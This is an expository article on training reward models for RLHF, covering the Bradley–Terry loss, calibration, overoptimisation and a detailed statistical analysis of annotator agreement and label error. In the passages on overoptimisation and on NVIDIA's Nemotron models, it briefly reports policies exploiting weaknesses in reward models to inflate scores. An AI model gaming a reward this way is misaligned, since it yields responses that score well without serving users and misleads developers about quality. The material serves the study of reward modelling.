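# Reward models trained on mixed categories of data and noisy human preferences

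## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers of language models train it on human comparisons, so that the responses people prefer get higher scores, and then use the scores to further train a second model, called the policy, which will talk to users. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano and colleagues trained reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots on people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, with which OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of written instructions. Its recipe is still the usual way of explaining RLHF.

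Comparisons are useful because many tasks have no right answer to check against. Most readers can pick the better of two poems about a goldfish, even though nobody can prove the choice correct. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

### From a choice to a score

In an example from the same course (Lambert, *Lecture 2*), a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response is a correct sentence about Rayleigh scattering, the tendency of air to scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator reads both and picks the first.

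Some interfaces ask annotators how much better the preferred response is, as well as which one they prefer. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training, almost everyone reduces the answer to a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. This discards the strength of the preference. Meta tried to keep it in Llama 2 by requiring a larger score gap for strongly preferred pairs, but dropped the idea in Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale.

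OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping every pair from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. The network processes the prompt and the response, and the number at the last token is the score, r.

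Something has to connect scores to choices, and the standard connection is an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The probability therefore depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73 percent and a gap of 3 means 95 percent.

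Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. That amounts to minimising a cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) = log(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))

If the reward model scores the Rayleigh sentence one point above the vague remark, the gap is 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the scores are reversed, the gap is −1, the probability drops to 0.269, and the loss rises to 1.313. Training pushes the gap upwards with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the annotator's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs where the model disagrees with the annotator therefore affect training most, even when the annotator's label is wrong.

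This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never compares an answer to a coding question with an answer to a roleplay prompt, and the data doesn't determine how scores on one prompt should compare with scores on another.

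The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that people's choices reflect a single scale. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert, who calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the theory.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the labelled winner higher. Random guessing gets 50 percent. Accuracy doesn't depend on the gap between the two scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5.

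A reward model converts the size of the gap between two responses' scores into a predicted probability, and it is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the higher-scored response is the labelled winner. Among all pairs with a gap of 1, this should happen about 73 percent of the time.

A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. If a calibrated model's scores differ by 1 on every pair in a set, it ranks 73 percent of the pairs correctly and has an average loss of 0.58. Multiplying every score by ten changes no rankings, so accuracy stays at 73 percent, but the model now assigns a probability of 99.995 percent to each response it ranks higher. The loss on each wrongly ranked pair rises from 1.3 to 10, and the average loss rises to about 2.7. A model that gives every response the same score has an average loss of only 0.69. If the order of the two responses is random, that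 model is calibrated, because it predicts even odds and the first response is preferred half the time, but it can't rank the responses.

A reward model can easily become overconfident in this way because, once it ranks a training pair correctly, it can lower the loss further by widening the gap between the two scores. With enough passes over the data, it will do this even on pairs where the annotators' choices were nearly random. This is one reason to stop training early. Lambert notes that developers typically train reward models for a single pass to avoid overfitting.

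### Using the score

How much calibration matters depends on how the reward model is used. The simplest use is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A developer can show that response to the user or collect many such responses and fine-tune on them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used the second method to build chat data for its largest open model, sampling several candidates from another company's model and using a reward model to select among them. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so the model with the tenfold scores would pick the same responses.

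Reinforcement learning uses the scores more fully. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. To stop the policy from drifting towards whatever strange text scores highest, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the response has become. With β at 0.1, a response that is now 148 times as likely as before loses half a point of reward. The size of the gaps between scores does matter here, because multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, unless the training algorithm rescales rewards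 first.

The reward score is only an estimate of what people prefer, and can be thought of as true quality plus an error. A search for high scores finds good responses, but also responses whose scores are inflated by large errors. A harder search finds more of the latter. Overoptimisation is the point at which further gains in reward score stop making responses better by people's actual preferences, or start making them worse. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty to mitigate it. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that any fault in the reward model directly affects what the policy learns, because the policy has no other source of information about preferences in this setup.

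### Scalar and generative reward models

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. The one that NVIDIA used for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each response, and then gives both a helpfulness score and a final ranking. NVIDIA trains such models by reinforcement learning on human preference data, so they still depend on annotators' labels.

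Whether generative reward models are better than scalar ones depends partly on size. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA cites several studies in which generative models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scalar models are ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that generative ones improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Lambert reports that general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges tend to do worse on benchmarks than trained reward models. This is compatible with NVIDIA's observation because the models he discusses were not trained to judge.

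### Three tests of generalisation

The claim that a reward model "generalises" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

The mildest test measures accuracy on pairs held back from training that belong to the same category, where a category is a kind of task or standard such as code, roleplay or safety. Ouyang and colleagues also tested on new labellers, with prompts from the same source. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent on labellers from the training groups and 69.6 percent on the group left out.

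A harder test uses pairs from other categories. A reward model trained on casual chat might have learned to favor warm, full answers, which is a poor way to judge code. Public benchmarks test something similar because they cover several categories. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, measures pairwise accuracy on fixed pairs grouped into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench uses trickier pairs, in which the losing response may contain only a subtle error and both responses appear in several styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted. A model that scores responses by length or formatting rather than quality is less accurate on these pairs.

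Neither benchmark covers the case that matters most in practice, responses written by a policy trained on the reward model's scores. Those responses don't exist when the test pairs are assembled, and training favors whatever scores well, including responses the reward model mistakenly overrates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 4 billion parameters against generative judges of the same size and tracked the policies' quality with a separate "Gold" Elo rating. Under a judge trained to reason before its verdict, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained under an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Which judge seemed better therefore depended on when training stopped. Among judges that gave only their answer, the trained judge stayed ahead of its off-the-shelf counterpart throughout. In a further experiment with judges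 saved at different stages of training, the most accurate judge on fixed pairs was not necessarily the best one to train against.

This is why Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". It stands in for the quality of the policy, which itself stands in for what people want.

### Preference-trained reward models in 2026

For many tasks, developers now avoid the problem by using a reward that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer matches the reference or code passes its tests. Such a reward takes very little compute and returns the same score every time, whereas *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a learned model as "an approximation the policy can find the holes in". The same guide recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be.

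*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA combined both kinds of reward in the main reinforcement-learning stage for its October 2026 models. Each sample goes to a checking program or a reward model, depending on the task. A solution to a competitive-programming problem earns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. For conversation, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher", mostly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. A generative reward model compared each response with a fixed one from another open model. NVIDIA then distilled this teacher, along with specialists in areas such as reasoning and agentic work, into Super, the larger of the two models. The alignment teacher supplied the signal for 20 percent of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30 percent in the second.

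NVIDIA reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy. Written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so the company built a larger reward model from the Ultra model itself and trained it on more data.

DeepSeek has moved further from the classic design. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it used rules and test cases on tasks that are easy to verify. On other tasks, it replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model and judges responses against written rubrics. DeepSeek says that this needs only a small and diverse set of human annotations. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference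 selection", but gives no detail on how those selections enter training. Some laboratories therefore rely less on the scalar Bradley–Terry model, but all three still use human preferences to differing degrees.

Those preferences usually cover many kinds of task and come from people who do not always agree. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, named these as the two remaining challenges in training reward models. One is that training a single reward model on various categories of data may hurt its generalisation through "multi-task disturbance". In Quan's small experiment, the model trained only on a given category did best on that category, for all three categories tested. The other is that human annotators generally agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, which Quan argues adds a lot of noise to the training data.

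## How often annotators agree and how much label error that implies

Quan concludes from agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent that preference datasets contain "a minimum of 25%" noise, which is 100 percent minus the top of the range. Researchers use figures like this to decide how much noise to add in experiments. But the three studies Quan cites measured different things, and the share of comparisons on which two people disagree is not the share of labels that are wrong.

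### Where the range comes from

The lowest agreement rates in the range come from an early OpenAI experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. In one task, people picked the happiest continuation of a book passage. In another, they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the paper's authors chose the same text 62 percent of the time on continuations and 61 percent on summaries, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picks.

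Hired labellers, not the authors, labelled the training data. According to the paper's appendix, labellers agreed with one another only 38 percent of the time on continuations and 46 percent on summaries, and with the authors 44 and 38 percent of the time. The main text instead gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors and labellers. The appendix is probably right, since it describes how the team made its estimates.

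The top of the range comes from the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The study showed people two summaries at a time, which raises chance agreement to 50 percent, and left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time across the training data. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (standard error 4 points). Given those errors, the difference is not good evidence that the labellers were more consistent than the researchers. These figures are averages, and agreement for individual labellers and pairs ranged from about 65 to 85 percent.

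Quan's third citation is to a 2023 project that used language models to simulate human feedback and hired crowdworkers to check the simulation. A crowdworker agreed 66 percent of the time with the majority vote of three others. Two individual crowdworkers would have agreed less often, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. The project had selected its crowdworkers for agreement, keeping 16 of 34 after a qualifying test.

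In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and that a separate group, whose labels weren't used for training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 comparisons of chatbot replies. It had vetted the crowdworkers mainly on how well they wrote, and hadn't filtered them by agreement.

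More recent figures fall on both sides of the range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The choices were hard by design, because the team had kept only the two best reports for each query. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, had three annotators pick the better of two responses. The three pairs of annotators agreed 61.2, 62.6 and 49.1 percent of the time, with the lowest figure slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

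At the other end, three PhD students who compared answers to Chinese prompts agreed 77 to 80 percent of the time, even though they could also declare a tie. Annotators for *TripScore* (2025), who compared travel plans and also had three possible verdicts, agreed just under 72 percent of the time. Quan's own annotators agreed 74 percent of the time before they discussed and settled on a final ranking.

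### Agreement beyond chance

To compare a four-way choice with a two-way choice, one has to allow for lucky matches. Cohen's kappa does this by measuring how far agreement has moved from the chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For a choice between two equally likely options, C is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2A − 1.

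The table applies this to the figures above. Where the source gives no chance level, the kappa is calculated as if every option were equally likely. The kappas for three-way choices are therefore upper limits, because chance agreement is higher if annotators use one verdict, such as a tie, less often than the others.

| Source | Whose choices | Options | Chance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
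| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors | 4 | 25% | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers | 4 | 25% | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 2 | 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeller and researcher | 2 | 50% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labellers | 2 | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
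| Ouyang and colleagues | Two held-out labellers | 2 | 50% | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 50% | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Simulation project, 2023 | Crowdworker and majority of three others | 2 | 50% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Quan | Two annotators | 2 | 50% | 74% | 0.48 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Two experts | 2 | 50% | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *AttuneBench* | Two annotators | 2 | 50% | 49–63% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
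| PhD students, Chinese prompts | Two students | 3 | 33% or more | 77–80% | up to 0.70 |
| *TripScore* | Two annotators | 3 | 33% or more | 71.7% | up to 0.58 |

The "60 percent" at the bottom of the usual range is one of the better results, because it was measured on four-way choices. Two people who agree on 60 percent of four-way choices have a kappa of 0.47, equivalent to 73 percent agreement on two-way choices. The labellers who produced the data for Ziegler and colleagues did much worse, with kappas equivalent to 59 and 64 percent agreement on two-way choices. So 60 percent is a fair figure for labellers who agree poorly, but the cited result comes from a different group doing a different task.

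Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, agreed on 97.75 percent of one set of yes-or-no judgements. Both said yes to almost everything, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77 percent and kappa was −0.010. *SpecEval* (2025) had the same problem when human raters checked whether responses complied with written rules, because most responses did. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), annotators agreed 89 percent of the time and had a kappa of only 0.25, but they scored 0.88 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that lopsided labels affect less. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among such measures, recommends also reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements.

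This problem mostly doesn't affect preference pairs. If the two responses appear in random order, each position should win about half the time, and kappa is the agreement rate rescaled. The experts who compared research reports had an agreement rate of 0.714 and a kappa of 0.428, which is 2 × 0.714 − 1.

The same annotators can look moderately or highly consistent depending on how a researcher treats ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Their agreement was only moderate (0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa). But in 63 percent of the disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68, equivalent to 84 percent agreement on a balanced two-way choice.

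Some datasets come with a weighted kappa, which also accounts for how strongly each annotator preferred a response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two public preference datasets. The calculation below can't use these values because it needs the plain agreement rate.

### From agreement to label error

Suppose that every pair has a correct winner and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e². So

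A = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the smaller value of e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

The quantity under the root is the kappa of a balanced two-way choice. If two annotators agree 75 percent of the time, kappa is 0.5, its root is 0.707, and the flip rate e is 0.146. If they agree 60 percent of the time, kappa is 0.2, its root is 0.447, and e is 0.276. Under these assumptions, the usual range of agreement corresponds to flip rates of about 15 to 28 percent.

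The flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because a disagreement involves one wrong label and one right one. With a flip rate of 15 percent, the first annotator is wrong and the second right on 12.75 percent of pairs, and the reverse happens on another 12.75 percent, so they disagree on 25.5 percent. On about 2 percent of pairs, both are wrong and therefore agree.

| Agreement between two annotators | Flip rate of a single label | Score of a perfect predictor on single labels | Error of a majority of three |
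|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 72% | 19% |
| 63% | 25% | 75% | 15% |
| 72% | 17% | 83% | 8% |
| 75% | 15% | 85% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% | 4% |

Quan's minimum of 25 percent fails this test. With a flip rate of 25 percent, annotators would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the minimum holds only for the lowest agreement rates in the range. Quan's own annotators agreed 74 percent of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 15 percent per label, and the discussion that followed may have removed some of those errors.

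Subtraction does work when one of the two judges is never wrong, because then every disagreement is the other's mistake. In general, two judges with flip rates e₁ and e₂ satisfy

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Anthropic's 63 percent agreement rate could therefore mean that its researchers and crowdworkers were each wrong about 25 percent of the time, or that the researchers were always right and the crowdworkers were wrong 37 percent of the time. The same equation gives an estimate for the 2023 crowdworkers, who agreed with a majority of three 66 percent of the time. If they were all equally reliable, each was wrong about 26 percent of the time, and two of them would have agreed on about 62 percent of pairs. Of Quan's three citations, this one best supports a figure of 25 percent, though as an estimate and not a minimum.

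The confusion has affected experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) cites the same three studies as evidence that human annotators often disagree about 25 percent of the time or more. To simulate this, it reversed 25 percent of its training labels. Two annotators with that flip rate would disagree 37.5 percent of the time, which is closer to the disagreement among Anthropic's crowdworkers than among the summarisation labellers cited for the 25 percent figure. Simulating 25 percent disagreement requires a flip rate of only about 15 percent.

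*TripScore* is unusual in making the conversion properly. For K options, with r as an annotator's accuracy and wrong choices spread evenly over the other options, agreement is

A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

With three options, agreement of 71.69 percent implies an accuracy of 83.9 percent. As a check, the team calculated how often all three annotators should give the same verdict and got about 59 percent, which matched the observed rate. The check is weak because a different pattern of errors would give a similar rate. If some comparisons were perfectly clear and annotators guessed on the rest, they would be unanimous about 58 percent of the time if they guessed between two of the verdicts and 62 percent if they guessed among all three. With only two options, the check would be uninformative, because pairwise agreement alone determines how often three annotators are unanimous.

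The same formula converts the 60 percent agreement between the authors in the four-way task into an accuracy of 76 percent. An error in this task means failing to pick the best of four texts, which isn't the same as reversing a pair. Picking a text as the best implies that it beats the other three, and someone who picks the second-best text is wrong about only one of those comparisons.

### The highest score a reward model can get

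Label errors also affect the test data. A reward model that always identified the better response would still be scored as wrong on every mislabeled pair, so its pairwise accuracy would be 1 − e, where e is the label error rate. That is 72 percent when annotators agree 60 percent of the time, and 85 percent when they agree 75 percent of the time.

The rate at which two experts agree is lower than the best score a model could achieve, though researchers often treat it as the ceiling. The paper on research reports calls its 71.4 percent agreement rate "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. It describes its own model's score of 65.68 percent as closing most of the gap, and attributes the remaining error largely to ambiguous pairs. But the 71.4 percent figure reflects the errors of two equally fallible experts. A model that made no errors would match one expert's labels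 about 83 percent of the time. The test labels were majority votes of at least three experts, which raises the ceiling to about 92 percent.

A measured accuracy can also be corrected for the errors in the test labels. If a model is right on a share q of pairs, independently of the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy M is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. Therefore

q = (M − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 8 percent of majority labels are flipped, a score of 65.68 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of about 69 percent. Most of the model's errors would then be real mistakes rather than the result of ambiguous pairs.

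InstructGPT's reward model predicted its training labellers' preferences with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The model was therefore about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller would be, but the formula puts the maximum accuracy at 84 percent.

Studies of other kinds of labels have reached the same conclusion. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that two human markers generally agree with each other less than a scoring system could agree with the average of their marks, and that the gap grows as the markers become noisier. Richie, Grover and Tsui made the point in the title of a 2022 simulation study, "Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance", which *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026)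 cites in its work on estimating ceilings.

Agreement with a panel's majority is even harder to interpret, because each rater's own vote counts towards that majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, sets a ceiling of 74.1 percent, the average share of its five raters who were on the winning side of a vote. Five people tossing coins would be on the winning side 69 percent of the time, so 74.1 percent is only a little above chance. It implies that two raters agreed on between 54 and 61 percent of pairs. A model has no vote in the panel's verdict, so it would score 50 percent by chance, and its score isn't comparable with the raters' 74.1 percent.

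### What a majority vote gains

If three annotators label each pair, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

e₃ = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

Taking the majority vote of three annotators lowers a flip rate of 28 percent to 19 percent and one of 15 percent to 6 percent, so good annotators gain proportionally more from voting. Three annotators who agree with each other 60 percent of the time still make more errors when they vote (19 percent) than a single annotator from a group that agrees 75 percent of the time (15 percent).

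Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers agreed with the researchers on pairs with enough labels. A single labeller agreed 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77 percent of the time. The formula predicts 78 percent for the majority. They still usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

### Where the formula breaks down

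The formula assumes that annotators err independently and at the same rate on every pair, and that every pair has a correct answer. None of these assumptions holds exactly for preference data, and each violation affects the estimate differently.

When annotators share a bias, agreement overstates their accuracy. Suppose that every annotator prefers a confident but false answer on 20 percent of pairs, and that on the rest they err independently 19 percent of the time. Two annotators then agree on 75 percent of pairs. If all errors were independent, that agreement would imply a flip rate of 15 percent, but about 35 percent of the labels are wrong. A majority vote of three annotators is still wrong on 28 percent of pairs, because voting can't correct an error that everyone makes.

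Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labellers rated the results highly. The team suggested that some labellers had used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Relying on this shortcut can raise agreement between labellers while moving their choices away from what the researchers wanted.

Agreement rates can't reveal whether shared bias has pushed the true error above 25 percent, but they do establish a minimum. If there is a correct answer, exactly one of two disagreeing annotators is wrong, so the average flip rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, whatever the pattern of errors. That minimum is 20 percent when agreement is 60 percent, and 12.5 percent when agreement is 75 percent.

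The formula underestimates label error when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are so clear that nobody errs, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Annotators will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the close ones, which is 75 percent overall. The formula gives a flip rate of 15 percent for that level of agreement, but the true average is 25 percent, because the rate is 0 on the clear pairs and 50 percent on the close ones.

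This is the worst case for a given agreement rate if errors are independent and no more than half of the annotators mislabel any pair. Then agreement of 75 percent, the top of the range, implies an average error of 15 to 25 percent, and agreement of 60 percent implies 28 to 40 percent.

In the same worst case, majority voting doesn't help, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. The highest accuracy a model can reach is then the agreement rate. The 71.4 percent bound for the research reports would be correct if experts had found every pair either obvious or impossible to judge. In practice, the highest accuracy a model can reach against their majority labels is between 71 and 92 percent.

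In the summarisation data, a majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers five percentage points more often than a single labeller did, close to the six-point gain expected if all pairs were equally difficult. If every error had come from guessing on impossible pairs, the majority vote would have produced no gain. The result rules out that extreme case fairly clearly, but sampling error of a point or two could hide a moderate spread in difficulty, and the data covers only one task.

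The last assumption, that a correct answer exists, is the hardest to defend. Ziegler and colleagues say that their questions had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the texts were similar. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which it defines as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, from disagreement that arises because a task draws on people's beliefs and experiences. It treats such disagreement as signal that researchers should record and analyse.

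Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement can be low even when every label correctly records what one person prefers. At a reward gap of 1, 73 percent of people prefer the first response, so two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61 percent. The arithmetic for the ceiling still applies, since a model that always picks the more popular response matches 73 percent of individual labels, but e is now the share of people who prefer the other response. With no errors to correct, a majority vote usually records the more popular choice and discards the information that about a quarter of people would have chosen differently.

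Two annotators in *AttuneBench* agreed 49.1 percent of the time, so 2A − 1 is negative and the formula has no solution. Agreement would be about 50 percent if the two annotators' choices were unrelated. *AttuneBench* attributes the low agreement to real differences in preference. A flip rate can't describe those differences, because there is no single correct label for either annotator to have reversed.

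## Why annotators disagree and which annotation methods reduce it

An agreement rate of 72 percent doesn't explain why annotators disagree on the other 28 percent of comparisons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and open a bakery. One response sets out the financial risks bluntly, and the other is warm and encouraging. Two annotators could prefer different responses for any of four reasons.

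| Cause | In the bakery example | Evidence that would identify it | Can better annotation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One annotator misses a false claim about business loans | The annotator withdraws the choice on seeing the mistake | Mostly, through training, tools and checks |
| Close call | The responses seem about equally good, so each annotator more or less guesses | The same person chooses differently on another day, mainly on pairs with little between them | No, but a tie option can record it |
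| Different weights on criteria | Both annotators find the blunt response more accurate and the warm one kinder, but weigh these qualities differently | Annotators agree on each criterion but not on the overall winner | Yes, if the developer sets the weights |
| Lasting difference in values | One annotator believes that people deserve hard truths, and the other that a chatbot shouldn't discourage anyone's ambitions | Each person makes the same choice again, and discussion doesn't change it | No, though instructions can stop it showing in the labels |

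Disagreements over weights and over values overlap, because people's values affect how they weigh accuracy against kindness. But annotators who give these qualities different weights may just have interpreted a vague task differently, and would accept a clarification of what the developer wants.

### Asking the same person twice

Retesting annotators separates inconsistency within one person from differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Participants first compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

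Differences between people can't explain these changes, because each person's choices were compared only with their own. Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would also agree about 68 percent of the time, near the middle of the usual 60 to 75 percent range. So agreement rates in that range don't prove that people want different things.

Participants kept their original choice in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent) when they had first rated it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (59 percent) when they had rated it "slightly better". Close calls would produce a gap like this, but its standard error is about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Close calls are a less likely explanation for the quarter of "much better" choices that participants didn't keep. Some of these changes probably came from slips, and some participants may have changed their minds about what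 they wanted from the answer.

All 75 original choices favoured one answer, and 32 percent of them changed. Some of these changes may have been to a rating of "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The 32 percent figure has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, and more if some of the ten participants were much less consistent than others.

A retest alone can't separate carelessness from close calls, as a model by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, makes clear. An annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. Even an attentive annotator doesn't always repeat a choice, and in effect guesses on a share δ of the pairs. The probability of making the same choice twice is then

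1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If this equals 0.68, η(1 − δ) must be 0.36. An annotator could produce that figure by reading every pair carefully but finding 64 percent too close to call, or by finding none too close to call but paying attention to only 36 percent.

To detect lasting differences in preference, a study would need several people to judge the same pairs twice. Suppose each person repeated 90 percent of their choices, but any two people agreed on only 65 percent. Two people with the same settled preferences would still agree 90 percent of the time, so the drop to 65 percent implies that their settled preferences differ on about 31 percent of the pairs. The October retest didn't allow this comparison because participants judged answers to their own questions.

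### Difficulty and discussion

Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed less often on harder comparisons. The researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries that the same trained policy had generated with a lot of randomness. They agreed on about 80 percent of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. The same team applied the same criteria throughout, so this 15-point difference is good evidence that some disagreement comes from close calls.

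Agreement rose to about 95 percent after the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other. In a discussion, one person can point out a detail that the other missed, and they can settle what a criterion means. At least for this team, most disagreements could be resolved.

But this doesn't mean that 95 percent of the labels were correct. On a close call, two people can agree because one gives way, and the flip-rate formula applies only to independent judgements. The researchers were also colleagues who had written the definition of a good summary together. Strangers discussing whether a chatbot should help with a morally contested request might not converge as they did.

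### Reasons for disputed labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for causes in Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot replies. They first scored the data with eight public reward models that do well on RewardBench. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7 percent of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19 percent. They call this 26 percent unreliable. This figure isn't an error rate, because the reward models also make mistakes and often disagreed with one another.

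The team then sampled 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement between the models and the human label. Three new annotators judged each pair. They could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. From these explanations, the team identified six causes of unreliable labels and estimated how common each was in three situations.

| Cause | All eight reward models rejected the original label | Both responses were bad | New annotators disagreed |
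|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
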